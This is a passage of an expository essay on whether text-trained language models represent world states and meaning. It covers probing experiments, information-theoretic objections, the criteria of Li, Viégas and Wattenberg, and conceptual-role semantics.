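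Two facts count in the models' favour. First, the hard cases in Alchemy require addition and knowledge of how colours mix as well as tracking. For example, adding 3 red to a beaker with 1 green gives 4 brown. Kim and Schuster accept that the failure might come from the test rather than from an inability to track. Second, the linear probe may have missed information in the encoder's activations. When Li and colleagues trained a full BART decoder to write out the final contents from those activations, it got 53.5% of complete states right, against 7.6% for the linear probe and 0% for a version with random weights. It would be hard to reach 53.5% by getting only unchanged and emptied beakers right. However, the decoder has many layers and could have worked out some of the contents itself from a well-organised encoding of the instructions, which a random network doesn't provide. The result makes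 it plausible that BART's encoder represented more than the linear probe found, but it doesn't show how much of the computation the encoder had already done.

The TextWorld scores should also be compared with a higher baseline. Some facts were true in every game, such as the position of a chest of drawers in the bedroom, and others were true in most. Kim and Schuster found that always giving the most common answer from the training data, without looking at the game, is right 88.5% of the time. T5's 96.9% closes about three quarters of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score, which is still a substantial result. The high baseline may also explain why Li and colleagues could read facts about one object from mentions of an unrelated object with a loss of only one to three percentage points, while in Alchemy the words for the wrong beaker were almost useless. If most facts about a TextWorld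 bedroom hold in every game, a probe can get them right even from mentions of an unrelated object.

Kim and Schuster responded by designing a test without these shortcuts, in which a model has to identify the contents of each of several boxes after a series of moves. Later work has used it to examine larger models. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) tested models with up to 70 billion weights, and *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examines how such models arrive at their answers.

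### Whether the model used what it recorded

A year after the original study, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2022), in *Baked-in State Probing*, tested whether BART's choice of next instruction reflected the contents of the beakers. They used the same Alchemy setup but no probe. For each of 100 test texts, BART ranked a set of possible next instructions by probability, and the researchers checked whether the top-ranked one could be carried out. For example, an instruction to throw out the orange liquid can be carried out only if some beaker contains orange liquid.

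BART chose a valid instruction 48% of the time. Picking at random succeeded 45.6% of the time, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points, because nearly half of the candidates were valid. Toshniwal and colleagues concluded that such models are "either not capturing the world state or not using it".

With 100 texts, the true rate could be as high as about 58%, so BART may have made some use of the contents, but the test does rule out reliable use. The intervention, in which 96% of BART's instructions were consistent with a beaker being empty, used artificial sentences from a template, with a single instruction that drained one beaker completely. Toshniwal and colleagues used the ordinary Alchemy setup, in which people's instructions include pouring and mixing. The two results are compatible if BART's decoder responded to a beaker having been emptied in a simple text and to little else, which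 Kim and Schuster's breakdown of the probe scores would also suggest.

Toshniwal and colleagues then trained BART on descriptions of the beakers' contents as well as on the instructions. One version learned to produce a description in some training examples and the next instruction in others. Another sometimes wrote the description before the instruction. Valid choices rose to 70% and 74%, and when prompted, the versions stated the contents of individual beakers correctly 92% and 90% of the time. So a network of BART's size can represent the contents and use them, but training on the instructions alone had not made it do so. The descriptions are strings too, but someone with access to the true contents had to pair them with the texts. Bender and Koller's claim doesn't cover a system that learns from such pairs.

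In *Language Modeling with Latent Situations*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2022) fine-tuned BART on TextWorld and on short stories about everyday physical events, and gave it 500 descriptions of the current situation during training. The descriptions reduced coherence errors by 4% and 7% respectively, and could help as much as 9,000 additional sentences of plain text. If text alone had already taught the model the relevant facts and how to use them, a few hundred descriptions should not have helped so much.

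By 2023 the claim had also become more modest. *Measuring and Manipulating State Representations in Neural Language Models*, Li's graduate thesis restating this research, describes the word-statistics and world-state accounts as "not mutually exclusive".

The thesis also distinguishes two causes of incoherent output. A model may infer the wrong situation from the text, or it may infer the right one and then write a sentence that doesn't fit it. Li and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that the original experiments couldn't separate the two.

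### What the narrow sense leaves out

Li and colleagues also acknowledged that, even in TextWorld, they could recover the complete state only 53.8% of the time, "in tasks that most humans would find very simple". Their worlds contained a handful of objects, and they noted that Bender and Koller's coconut catapult belongs to a far richer world.

They also used only the simplest part of dynamic semantics. Linguists developed the theory largely to explain how words such as "a", "every" and "not" affect what later sentences can refer to. After "A farmer worked in the field", a speaker can continue with "He dreamed of the harvest", because the first sentence has added a particular farmer to the information state. After "Every farmer worked in the field", the same continuation is odd, because there is no particular farmer for "he" to refer to. The beaker and TextWorld experiments don't depend on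 such differences.

*Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested six models by comparing the probabilities they gave to acceptable and odd continuations. The largest open model had 8 billion weights. The Llama models got the contrast between "a" and "every" right about 75% of the time, while people were almost always right. All six models also gave a higher probability to "It was away on the meadow" after "The farmer owned a cow" than after "The farmer didn't own a cow".

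That preference depended on wording. When Zhu and colleagues put "in fact" at the start of the continuation, all six models instead favoured the text in which the farmer had no cow. People's judgements stayed the same. The added phrase doesn't change which animals the text has introduced, so a model that relied on an information state should have kept its original preference.

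## The objection that a recovered state is only a function of the input

Better texts and stricter controls could answer most of the complaints about the beaker experiments, but another objection would remain even if a linear probe identified every beaker's contents correctly. A network computes its activations from the text it receives, and the opening list and instructions in that text also determine what each beaker contains. The probe therefore matches one function of the text with another, and the experiment involves no actual beakers. A sceptic can conclude that the researchers have found only a complicated fact about strings of symbols, which the network was built to model.

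People mean different things by this objection. Some mean that the information was in the text before the network processed it. Others suspect that the probe, not the network, computed the state. Still others think that a state that follows from the symbols is nothing more than those symbols.

### Information that was already in the text

The most formal statement comes from Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information, which is how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

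I(T; S) = H(T) − H(T | S)

Here T is the fact of interest and S is the sentence. H(T) is the average uncertainty about T, measured in bits, and H(T | S) is the average uncertainty that remains given S. For example, suppose a lamp is initially off, and a log records whether someone pressed its switch (1) or not (0) at each of three moments. If a press is as likely as not at each moment, the lamp is equally likely to end up on or off, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The log removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information is 1 bit.

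According to the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, no function f can increase this quantity:

I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S)

Anyone who has a text can compute a function of it, so the result can't contain more information about a property such as syntax than the text does. This theorem, the data-processing inequality, applies to every network, however large or well trained, because its activations are a function of the text. Pimentel and colleagues add the mild assumption that no two sentences produce exactly the same activations. One could then in principle reconstruct the sentence from its activations, so both contain the same information about its syntax. Under the heading "You Know Nothing, BERT", they conclude that by this measure it makes no sense to search BERT's activations for syntax, because the answer is known in advance.

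The argument also applies to a network with random weights if its activations differ from sentence to sentence. The untrained network in the beaker study had the same information as T5 when measured by mutual information. The linear probe still did clearly better on T5, so training changed something that mutual information doesn't measure.

Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that BERT may make information easier to extract, and they call for a rigorous way to measure this. Their own results show the need for one. BERT's activations determine the word, so in theory they contain at least as much information about parts of speech as a fixed list of numbers for each word. Yet in six of eleven languages, Pimentel and colleagues estimated that the activations contained less. They attributed this to the limited data for training the probes.

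Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, then proposed a measure of information for an observer who has to learn from a limited number of examples. Ordinary mutual information assumes an observer who already knows all the true probabilities. They proved that the data-processing inequality does not hold for the new measure, so processing can add usable information. Processing can also do harm, since with very little data the learner did worse with BERT's long vectors than with a much simpler predictor. As the data grow without limit, the inequality holds again, provided that the truth is among the hypotheses the learner considers.

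What an observer can learn from an input depends on what the observer already knows. For example, the name "Reykjavik" gives a latitude only to someone who knows where the city is. If training has made the latitude readable from a language model's activations, a probe fitted on other cities can recover it. A probe given only the letters of the name would have to rely on patterns in spelling.

### What a linear readout cannot recover

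The lamp is on at the end if the number of presses is odd. Mathematicians call this property the parity of the three bits. Suppose a linear probe receives the raw log, with entries x₁, x₂ and x₃, and computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b. It answers "on" if the score is positive and "off" if it is negative. Four of the eight possible logs are enough to show that this can't work:

| Log | Lamp | What the score requires |
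|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | Off | b < 0 |
| 1 1 0 | Off | w₁ + w₂ + b < 0 |
| 1 0 0 | On | w₁ + b > 0 |
| 0 1 0 | On | w₂ + b > 0 |

Adding the two "off" conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, and adding the two "on" conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. No choice of weights satisfies both. The same conflict arises among the four logs that end in 1, so a linear probe misclassifies at least two of the eight logs. It can reach 75% accuracy by predicting "on" whenever there are fewer than two presses, but this rule is wrong when there are no presses.

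A network with three hidden units could process the log. The first unit outputs 1 if there was at least one press, the second if there were at least two, and the third if there were three.

| Presses | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₁ − h₂ + h₃ | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Off |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | On |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Off |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | On |

A weighted sum of the hidden units now gives the right answer every time. The hidden layer has less information than the log, about 1.8 bits instead of 3, because it no longer distinguishes a press at the first moment from a press at the second. Both contain exactly 1 bit about the lamp. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, but a linear probe that succeeds on the hidden layer relies on a computation that the network has already done and the probe could not do itself.

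The result depends on how the network receives the log. If each of the eight logs had its own input symbol, a linear probe could assign "on" or "off" to each symbol. A large layer of random units would usually make parity readable too, because it gives the probe enough numbers to separate eight cases. Even a linear probe therefore needs a comparison with an untrained network.

### Whether the probe did the work

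A probe with its own hidden units could build the three counting units and score 100% on the raw log. Pimentel and colleagues cite the general theorem that a large enough single hidden layer can represent any function of such inputs.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell raised this problem in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), an essay that discusses Othello-GPT. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps. At first, only nonlinear probes recovered the state of the board accurately. Mitchell was unimpressed, because such probes might have calculated the board state from a compressed list of moves. She reconsidered when other researchers later found linear probes that worked.

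Pimentel and colleagues reject the distinction between a network encoding a fact and a probe learning to compute it. By their definition, the best probe for measuring information is the most accurate one, however it succeeds. But someone who wants to know what the network computes still has to separate the network's computation from the probe's. Individual studies can test which of the two computes the fact. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023), for example, describes an experiment that changes what the commands in a program mean and fits a new probe.

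### Whether there is anything besides the symbols

No probe will satisfy someone who thinks the state is a property of the symbols. In the slides mentioned earlier, Bender suggests "corpus model" as a better name for a language model. On this view, the position of a disc after twenty moves is a fact about a string, just as the string's length is.

Some defenders of language models hold a similar view. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) follows the linguist Witold Mańczak in treating language as the totality of texts. On this view, a model of texts isn't missing a deeper part of language, and it makes factual errors because it models only language. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) takes the milder position that models learn the simplified picture of the world that people use and express in writing, rather than the physical world itself.

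But symbols don't determine a state by themselves. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that a list of Othello moves determines a board only together with the rules and a convention that assigns each symbol to a square. Othello-GPT received neither. Similarly, without the rules of the three-square game, R R L R is just four letters and doesn't place the counter on square 3. A network could also compute many different functions of its input. For example, there are 256 yes-or-no functions of a three-bit log, and parity is one of them. Every deterministic network computes some function of its input, so the interesting question is why training led it to compute the state.

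The sceptic can reply that the rules leave traces in the strings. In the three-square game, for example, L never comes first. The rules must leave such traces, since the network had nothing else to learn from. But if "form" includes every function a learner could infer from regularities in strings, then nothing found inside a text-trained model could count as more than form. The sceptic's claim would be true by definition, and experiments could not test it.

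The recovered state could still represent more than one thing. Suppose the log records a ferry instead, which starts on the west bank and crosses the river whenever the entry is 1. It ends on the east bank exactly when the lamp would have been on. The same hidden units track both, and only the researcher's labels differ. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, separates whether a model with only text can represent anything from what it represents. The parity network has a state that changes as lamps and ferries do, but nothing in the network makes that state about the lamp rather than the ferry. Ordinary text is less ambiguous, because passages about lamps also mention bulbs and darkness, which fit ferries badly. Whether such connections could ever leave just one interpretation is a question about reference.

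### The criteria of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg

In their 2025 paper, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg tried to say when a recovered state is more than a trivial consequence of the data or the task. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that a network steers using pictures from a camera. The diagram below shows how the parts relate:

```
        f₁        f₂
   X ------> Z ------> Y
   ^         |
 α |         | g
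   |         v
   W ------> M
        φ₁
```

W is the world, here a living room. The observation process α produces the data X, which are the camera's pictures. The first part of the network, f₁, turns X into activations Z, and the second part, f₂, turns Z into the output Y, the commands to the motors. M is the world model, here the robot's position on a floor plan. The function φ₁ maps the room to this simplified description, and g is the probe.

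The activations contain a world model if g(f₁(α(w))) = φ₁(w) for every state w of the world. That is, observing the room, running the network halfway and applying the probe gives the same position as looking at the room and marking the robot on the plan. In practice the match only has to be close.

Both g and φ₁ must come from classes of simple functions that the researcher chooses in advance. Otherwise one could pick any g and call its output a model. In a footnote, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg concede to the sceptic that success with a complicated probe would show that the data were sufficient to reconstruct M and that the network had not destroyed the information, which is "largely a statement about the data X". They add further conditions to exclude other trivial cases.

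A world model is *learned* if no permitted simple function h of the data satisfies h(x) = g(f₁(x)). The parity of three bits meets this condition when the permitted functions are linear. The counter's position in the three-square game doesn't, because the numbers of Rs and Ls determine it.

Their first example of failure uses co-occurrence counts, which record how often words appear near each other. Simple linear summaries of these counts already reflect relations like that between a country and its capital. If a network received the counts as data, finding these relations in its activations would not show that it had learned them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a similar point in *muddles about models* (2023). Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark had used linear probes to read the coordinates of places from a language model and described the result as support for "literal world models".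 Marcus replied that older methods had already inferred rough geography from text, since Dallas and Austin, for example, both appear in sentences about Texas.

Garg measured how much of Gurnee and Tegmark's result the place names themselves could explain. Short letter sequences from the names predicted coordinates worldwide with an R² of 0.61, and the published probes closed 63% to 77% of the gap between that and a perfect score. For places in New York City, the letter sequences reached an R² of 0.33, while the probes reached 0.22 for a smaller model and 0.36 for a larger one. Spelling may therefore account for the New York result, though it can't account for the worldwide one.

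This doesn't refute Marcus, whose argument is about the training text rather than the names. When a language model is given "Dallas", the input is just the name, without a table of counts, so any association with Texas comes from the model's weights. The model's map can therefore be learned, relative to that input, and still be a summary of which places people mention together. Whether it meets the condition depends on whether "the data" means the input or the training text.

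A theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens provides another example. Under mild conditions, 2n + 1 successive observations of a single quantity are enough to reconstruct the state of a system with n dimensions, up to a smooth change of coordinates. Five successive angles would therefore be enough to reconstruct the state of a pendulum, which consists of its angle and speed. Suppose a network sees only a series of angles and learns to predict the next one, and researchers then find both angle and speed in its activations. This would not show that the network had discovered a hidden quantity, since the speed could already be recovered from the angles it was given.

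A world model is *emergent* if no simple function of the output gives it, that is, if no permitted h satisfies h(f₂(z)) = g(z). This sense of the word is unrelated to abilities that appear suddenly during training. If a network is trained to rate the sentiment of reviews and its supposed world model is the sentiment, that model is not emergent, because the network is trained to output it. The counter's square is not emergent either, because the legal next moves determine it.

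The remaining condition is that the model uses M to produce its output. A world model is *causally complete* if some function φ₂ of M gives the whole output, so that φ₂(g(z)) = f₂(z). This is a demanding standard for a language model. A *causal* world model only has to determine some aspect of the output that varies, as the activation in the Amazon review network determined whether the text was favourable. The condition fails if the activations have two separate parts and the world model is in one while the later layers use only the other. The computer scientist Ernest Davis suspected something like this in Gurnee and Tegmark's study. In an email that Marcus describes, Davis noted that their map put a number of North American cities in the Atlantic, and bet that the model would not use those positions if asked for distances.

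Li, Viégas and Wattenberg recommend testing the condition on activations that no real input produces. Copying beaker 2's description from one encoding into another was such a test. They see the beaker result as evidence for at most a *local* world model, which may work only on texts from the domain the researchers tuned the network on.

The criteria make it possible to test the complaint that the information was already in the input, by checking whether a simple function of the input would have done as well. They are less useful against the claim that there is nothing besides the symbols, because W may be purely mathematical. One example is a world that consists of pairs of numbers. So someone who thinks that an Othello board is a pattern in strings can accept that Othello-GPT meets every condition.

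### Perceivers and lookup tables

One reply is that perception also depends on input, so if this dependence ruled out a world model, brains wouldn't have one either. For example, rats have neurons called place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular spot. By the data-processing inequality, these cells can carry no more information about the room than the signals that reach the rat's brain. Researchers still take them to represent the rat's location, not only the state of its eyes and whiskers.

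This is a good answer to the argument from information. It is weaker against the view that there are only symbols, because the room causes the rat's signals, and the rat can cross the room to check. A language model's input comes from people who chose words by conventions that the model has to infer. In the diagram, a camera and a writer are both versions of α, but Bender and Koller argue that they are not alike.

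Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), give another reason not to put much weight on whether a state carries information. They survey theories of mental representation and find five conditions: the state carries information, causes behaviour, supports familiar patterns of reasoning, has a structure that mirrors what it represents, and arose through some process of selection. They argue that language models meet all five. A sheet of paper with a list of Othello moves carries information about the board, given the rules, but it doesn't use that information to choose a move. The data-processing inequality limits only how much information a state can carry, so it doesn't bear on the other four conditions.

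A different reply is that dynamic semantics treats the meaning of a sentence as a function, and Bender and Koller do the same for a Java program. If a network computes such a function, it is odd to object that the result is only a function of the input.

However, computing the right function isn't enough. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the moves in a table, and that it would be unhelpful to say this program has a model of the game. Tables become impractical as inputs grow. For a log of 40 entries, a table would need about 1.1 trillion rows, while 40 counting units could compute the same function. A network that succeeds on many long logs that weren't in its training data can't have stored them all, although it may still rely on a mix of partial rules. This reply also doesn't settle what the state is about, since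 the function is the same for the lamp and the ferry.

### States that the text leaves open

Of the three claims, the one about information justifies only asking for a baseline, and the one about probes justifies only using controls. The claim that there is nothing besides the symbols partly holds. If the text fixes a state, a sceptic can always redescribe the correctly recovered state as a fact about the string. The text does fix the state in both the beaker texts and Othello. In Garg's terms, the ceiling for an Othello probe, meaning the best possible prediction from the full input, is exactly 1.

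Many texts do not fully determine the state they describe. Suppose the third entry in the lamp's log is smudged, and people pressed the switch at that moment in 20% of earlier logs. The best prediction is that nobody pressed it, which is right 80% of the time. No network can do better from the log, so if a probe reliably did, something else in the data must indicate the answer.

Garg studied this in small transformers that combined the results of several simulated studies. The true effect differed from one study to the next by a hidden amount, which the networks had to infer. When the noise within each study increased, a probe's R² for the hidden amount fell from 0.64 to 0.34, but the highest achievable R² also fell, from 0.76 to 0.40. The probe reached 84% of the maximum before the increase and 85% after it.

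With the smudged log, a network can at most represent the possibilities and their probabilities. That representation is still a function of the input, but the 20% isn't written in the log. The network has to have learned it in training and combine it with the two entries it can read, so open texts test more than the beaker texts did. They also show how reading about a lamp differs from being in the room with it. Someone in the room can look up and see whether the lamp is on, while a reader with only the log, human or machine, can't do better than 80%.

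## The view that a model can have meaning without reference

Someone who has only the log can't see the lamp, but still knows that it can't be both on and off, and that another press would change it. Some philosophers and psychologists think that knowing such connections is most of what it takes to know what "on" means. If they are right, a model could learn much of a word's meaning from text alone. Defenders of this middle position agree with Bender and Koller that a model trained only on text lacks something, but deny that it lacks meaning altogether.

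Piantadosi and Hill (2022) give the main statement of this view in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. They argue that Bender and Koller assume, but do not show, that the key to meaning is reference, the relation between an expression and the thing it picks out.

### Words that refer to nothing

"Justice" and "wit" are meaningful although there is no object to point to. People also understand phrases for things that don't exist, such as "aphid-sized accordion", or that couldn't exist, such as "perpetual motion machine". San Francisco has no king, but Piantadosi and Hill can still reason that if it had one, he would live in the Presidio.

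Reference isn't enough for meaning either. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but people once took them for two different objects. If the expressions meant only the planet, anyone who understood both would have known that they referred to the same thing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* makes the related point that a device whose responses were caused only by red things still wouldn't have the concept of red, because someone with the concept also knows that red things are coloured and aren't blue.

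Piantadosi and Hill's most detailed example is the postage stamp. Nobody has thought about every possible kind of stamp, but people would accept one made of clear glass, one too small to see or one larger than a house if customers paid for it and attached it to a letter to have the letter delivered. The meaning of "stamp" therefore seems to depend on "payment", "letter" and "delivery". When credit cards became a new form of payment, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

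The example shows that no particular appearance is essential to stamps, but reference could still matter, since one could say that "stamp" refers to whatever plays this part in the postal system. Piantadosi and Hill partly agree. They think the right relations to other concepts let a person work out what a word refers to, and they treat reference as one optional part of a word's role.

### What a conceptual role is

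The theory behind this argument, conceptual-role semantics, developed from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that "the meaning of a word is its use in the language". The remark is too broad, because "um" has a use but no meaning. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wilfrid Sellars was arguably the first to put one kind of use, inference, at the centre of a theory of meaning. On this account, understanding "brother" means being prepared to infer "x is a brother" from "x is a male sibling", and "x has parents" from "x is a brother".

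Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, described how a physical system could have such roles. Suppose a mind contains the sentence "Felix is a cat → Felix is an animal". The arrow means "if … then" if it has effects like these:

- When the mind also contains "Felix is a cat", it tends to add "Felix is an animal".
- When it contains "Felix is not an animal", it tends to add "Felix is not a cat".
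- When it faces the question "Is Felix an animal?", it tends to search for "Felix is a cat".

Only some effects count. If one person draws the conclusion more slowly than another, they don't necessarily mean different things by it.

Many conceptual roles depend on one another. For example, physics students can't learn what "force" means before learning what "mass" means, or the reverse, because each definition uses the other. Block (1998) points out in *Semantics, conceptual role* that students learn the terms together, by solving problems with them. Piantadosi and Hill add that most people can say little about what force and mass ultimately are, but their thoughts about f = ma still have meaning.

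Piantadosi and Hill argue that text can reveal these roles because people's concepts produced it. A learner may be able to work backwards from the text to the concepts, as astronomers can infer a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They also cite Takens's theorem and similar results, mainly to warn against relying on intuition about what a learner can recover. No one has shown that text meets the conditions of such a theorem.

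There is a more direct result for inference. The philosopher Hartry Field proposed in 1977 that two sentences A and B have the same conceptual role if

P(A | C) = P(B | C) for every other sentence C

A language model also computes conditional probabilities, but they are probabilities of what text comes next, whereas Field's are degrees of belief. Given "The chest is empty", a reader should be certain that there is nothing in the chest. But a writer is unlikely to continue with "There is nothing in the chest", because the reader already knows it.

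Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) proved in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* that one can recover which sentences entail which others from a model's probabilities, provided that the writers of the training text are cooperative and the model has learned the probabilities of the text perfectly. Cooperative writers try to be informative without wasting words, as *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024) explains. A sentence that already follows from the previous one takes effort to write and adds no information, so these writers tend to leave it out, and entailment therefore affects which sentences occur together. The proof shows that form can contain enough information to recover inferential relations. It doesn't establish what any existing model has learned, because real writers often repeat themselves or spell out consequences, and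 real models are imperfect.

### What a world state would add

A fixed set of associations between words can't supply the whole role of "the chest", because what a reader may infer about the chest changes once Anna takes the key. To use the phrase properly, a model has to use earlier sentences to determine which later ones are acceptable. A representation of the chest's contents would do this in much the same way as Block's sentences about Felix. "Anna takes the key" would change the representation, making "Anna takes an apple out of the chest" unlikely and "Anna puts her hat in the chest" reasonable.

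Piantadosi and Hill mention Li and colleagues' experiments only briefly, as evidence that models update their representations of objects and situations and that these representations affect what the models write. On Piantadosi and Hill's theory, interventions are better evidence than probes because, according to Block, a conceptual role includes the effects a state would have had in other circumstances, and only an intervention tests those.

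The beaker intervention tested only one way of emptying a beaker, which was draining it. Pouring out the last unit also empties it. If a representation means "empty", both actions should produce it, and it should have the same effects afterwards. A stricter experiment would copy activations from a text in which someone pours out the last unit and insert them into a text in which someone drains the beaker. If both sets of activations represent the same state, the model's predictions about what comes next should hardly change.

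### What evidence about internal structure can show

Piantadosi and Hill say that a model's training data and architecture can't settle which meanings it has, because neither reveals how its internal states are related. Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, develops this into a research programme on whether language models could serve as models of adult human understanding. Pavlick argues that neither success nor failure on tests is strong evidence either way until researchers know how the models produce their answers. Pavlick called this optimistic position the minority opinion among those who work most closely on the question. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in a 2022 survey of the wider field, about half of researchers in natural language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

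One test is whether a model reuses its representations. "Jo loves Sam" and "Sam loves Jo" should involve the same representations of Jo, Sam and loving, in different arrangements. Pavlick describes an experiment on networks that classified images under invented names such as "dax". The names depended on shape, layout and line style, which the researchers never labelled. The networks represented a circle the same way in images with different names, and the researchers could delete information about shape without affecting information about layout.

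Another test is whether changing one fact in a model also changes related inferences. In one study that Pavlick cites, researchers altered a language model's record of Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, and the model's predictions about his professional achievements changed to match. This is closer to a conceptual role than a change in one answer would be. But Pavlick acknowledged that there was not yet comparable evidence for logical inference. More recently, *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) identified a part of the activations in which concepts have a coherent relational structure and found that it was central to the models' inferences. The models could still reach some answers by other routes when it was removed, and the evidence that smaller models relied on it was less clear.

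Pavlick also proposes comparing a text-only model's concepts with those of a system that has perception. They are isomorphic if some mapping between them preserves every concept and every relation. Pavlick's example is someone lost in the woods who learns which ways are north and east, and can then work out south and west. Suppose a model has learned only that north, east, south and west form a ring in which each is next to two others. There are eight ways to match this ring to the real directions, four rotations and their mirror images. Showing the model north leaves two, because east and west could still be swapped. Showing it east as well leaves one. The model learned the ring without examples, but needed two to match it to the real directions.

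Pavlick notes that matching representations would be only a first step, since two systems could still compute different things with them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that models may have similar internal geometries but respond to different properties of their input.

### Roles that could belong to anything

Most of the objections concern what is left without a connection to the world. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) respond to Piantadosi and Hill with the example of "and". They grant that its meaning comes from two rules of inference, and that a language model follows both. One rule leads from A and B separately to "A and B", and the other leads from "A and B" to each part. But an electronic AND-gate has the same structure, since its output voltage is high only when both inputs are high, and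 no one thinks that its voltages express thoughts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that a model's "and" means conjunction only if the sentences it joins already have content, and they deny that these sentences do.

The gate doesn't even determine which logical word it stands for. If high voltage means true, it computes "and". If high voltage means false, the same gate computes "or":

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high means true | If high means false |
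|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low | False, false → false | True, true → true |
| Low, high | Low | False, true → false | True, false → true |
| High, high | High | True, true → true | False, false → false |

Piantadosi and Hill can reply that they never proposed to identify one word's meaning in isolation, since they say a symbol means "and" only if it combines in the right way with symbols for true and false. The sentences that "and" joins also have conceptual roles, so a defender of the theory would reject Hattiangadi and Schoubye's premise that these sentences have no content. This is a fair reply to the example of the gate, which has very few connections, but it doesn't prove that a large network of roles has only one interpretation. The lamp and the ferry show how a small network can have two interpretations.

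Philosophers who accept conceptual roles disagree about whether those roles should explain reference. Block's 1986 theory divides meaning into two factors, a conceptual role inside the head and a separate relation to the world. He builds on Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about a distant planet with a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Block imagines two physically identical people, one on Earth and one on that planet, whose trousers catch fire and who each jump into a pool of what they call "water". The conceptual role they share explains why both jump, but their words refer to different liquids. Text might supply the first factor, but the second would need its own theory, such as one based on the causal history of words.

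Defenders of Piantadosi and Hill often draw on Gilbert Harman's work, but Harman insisted that a conceptual role includes relations to things in the world. He made this claim in a 1987 article reproduced in the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*. If he was right, a model trained only on text would have incomplete roles for many words because it would lack those relations.

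### When two systems mean the same thing

For Block, "the crucial question" is what makes two conceptual roles the same. Suppose Anna infers "dangerous" from "tiger" and Ben doesn't. If every inference counts, they mean different things by "tiger", and so do almost any two people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* explains that the inferences someone makes with one word depend on what they mean by others, so the difference also spreads to other words. On this view, any training step that changed a language model's inferences would change what its words mean. If only inferences that are true by definition count, Block points out that "cat" and "dog" might have the same role.

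Block answered by replacing sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity. This suits language models, because a word's role in a model could overlap with its role in people more for some words than for others. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that one can't count shared inferences without already knowing which concepts are the same. Pavlick's isomorphism test partly answers this objection, because it compares the whole pattern of relations before matching individual concepts. But several ways of matching the concepts can fit the same pattern, as the ring of directions shows.

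Errors cause another difficulty. If a model sometimes lets Anna take an apple out of an empty chest, its dispositions alone don't determine whether it is using "empty" wrongly or correctly using a slightly different concept. Some philosophers, notably Robert Brandom, therefore define roles by the inferences that people ought to make. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) uses this version of the theory against world models. It argues that someone who says the chest is empty takes on commitments that others can challenge, and that representations get their content from this practice, so a more detailed internal representation would bring a model no closer to meaning. Experiments on activations can't settle this disagreement, because they can reveal a model's dispositions but not its commitments.

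### Meaning and intention

Piantadosi and Hill's examples also only partly count against Bender and Koller, whose definition of meaning requires a communicative intent, not an existing object. A speaker can intend to say something about a king of San Francisco even though there isn't one, so the example doesn't contradict the definition.

Piantadosi and Hill treat intentions separately, arguing that a model's words express a meaning if they come from internal states with the right conceptual roles. They also think models probably do some implicit planning. Pavlick questions whether meaning requires communication, citing Harman's distinction between using symbols to communicate and using them to calculate. Someone might invent a notation to solve a problem and never show it to anyone, and its symbols would still mean something. This is a good counterexample to the claim that meaning always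 depends on communicative intent, but it is less helpful for language models because the inventor decided what the symbols would stand for.

### What the middle position predicts

If meaning comes in degrees, a text-only model should learn the meanings of some words better than others. Harman thought that colour concepts depend heavily on perception, number concepts more on inference, and logical words perhaps entirely on inference. Text should therefore supply more of the meaning of "because" than of "red". The claim that meaning cannot be learned from form gives no reason to expect this difference, although Bender and Koller could accept it as a difference in how well text reflects meaning. The claim about world states doesn't predict the difference either, because it concerns the situations a text describes.

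Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They compared models with people on about 4,442 words, using human ratings that included a set from 829 people. The models matched people on features unrelated to the senses and movement, but not on sensory and motor ones. This fits the prediction, though a numerical rating of a single word is only indirect evidence about its role in inference. In a later study, *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, further training on some human ratings substantially improved the models' sensory and motor judgements. Those ratings record people's experience of the world, so they may have supplied some of what the text lacked. They may also have taught the models to use information they already had.

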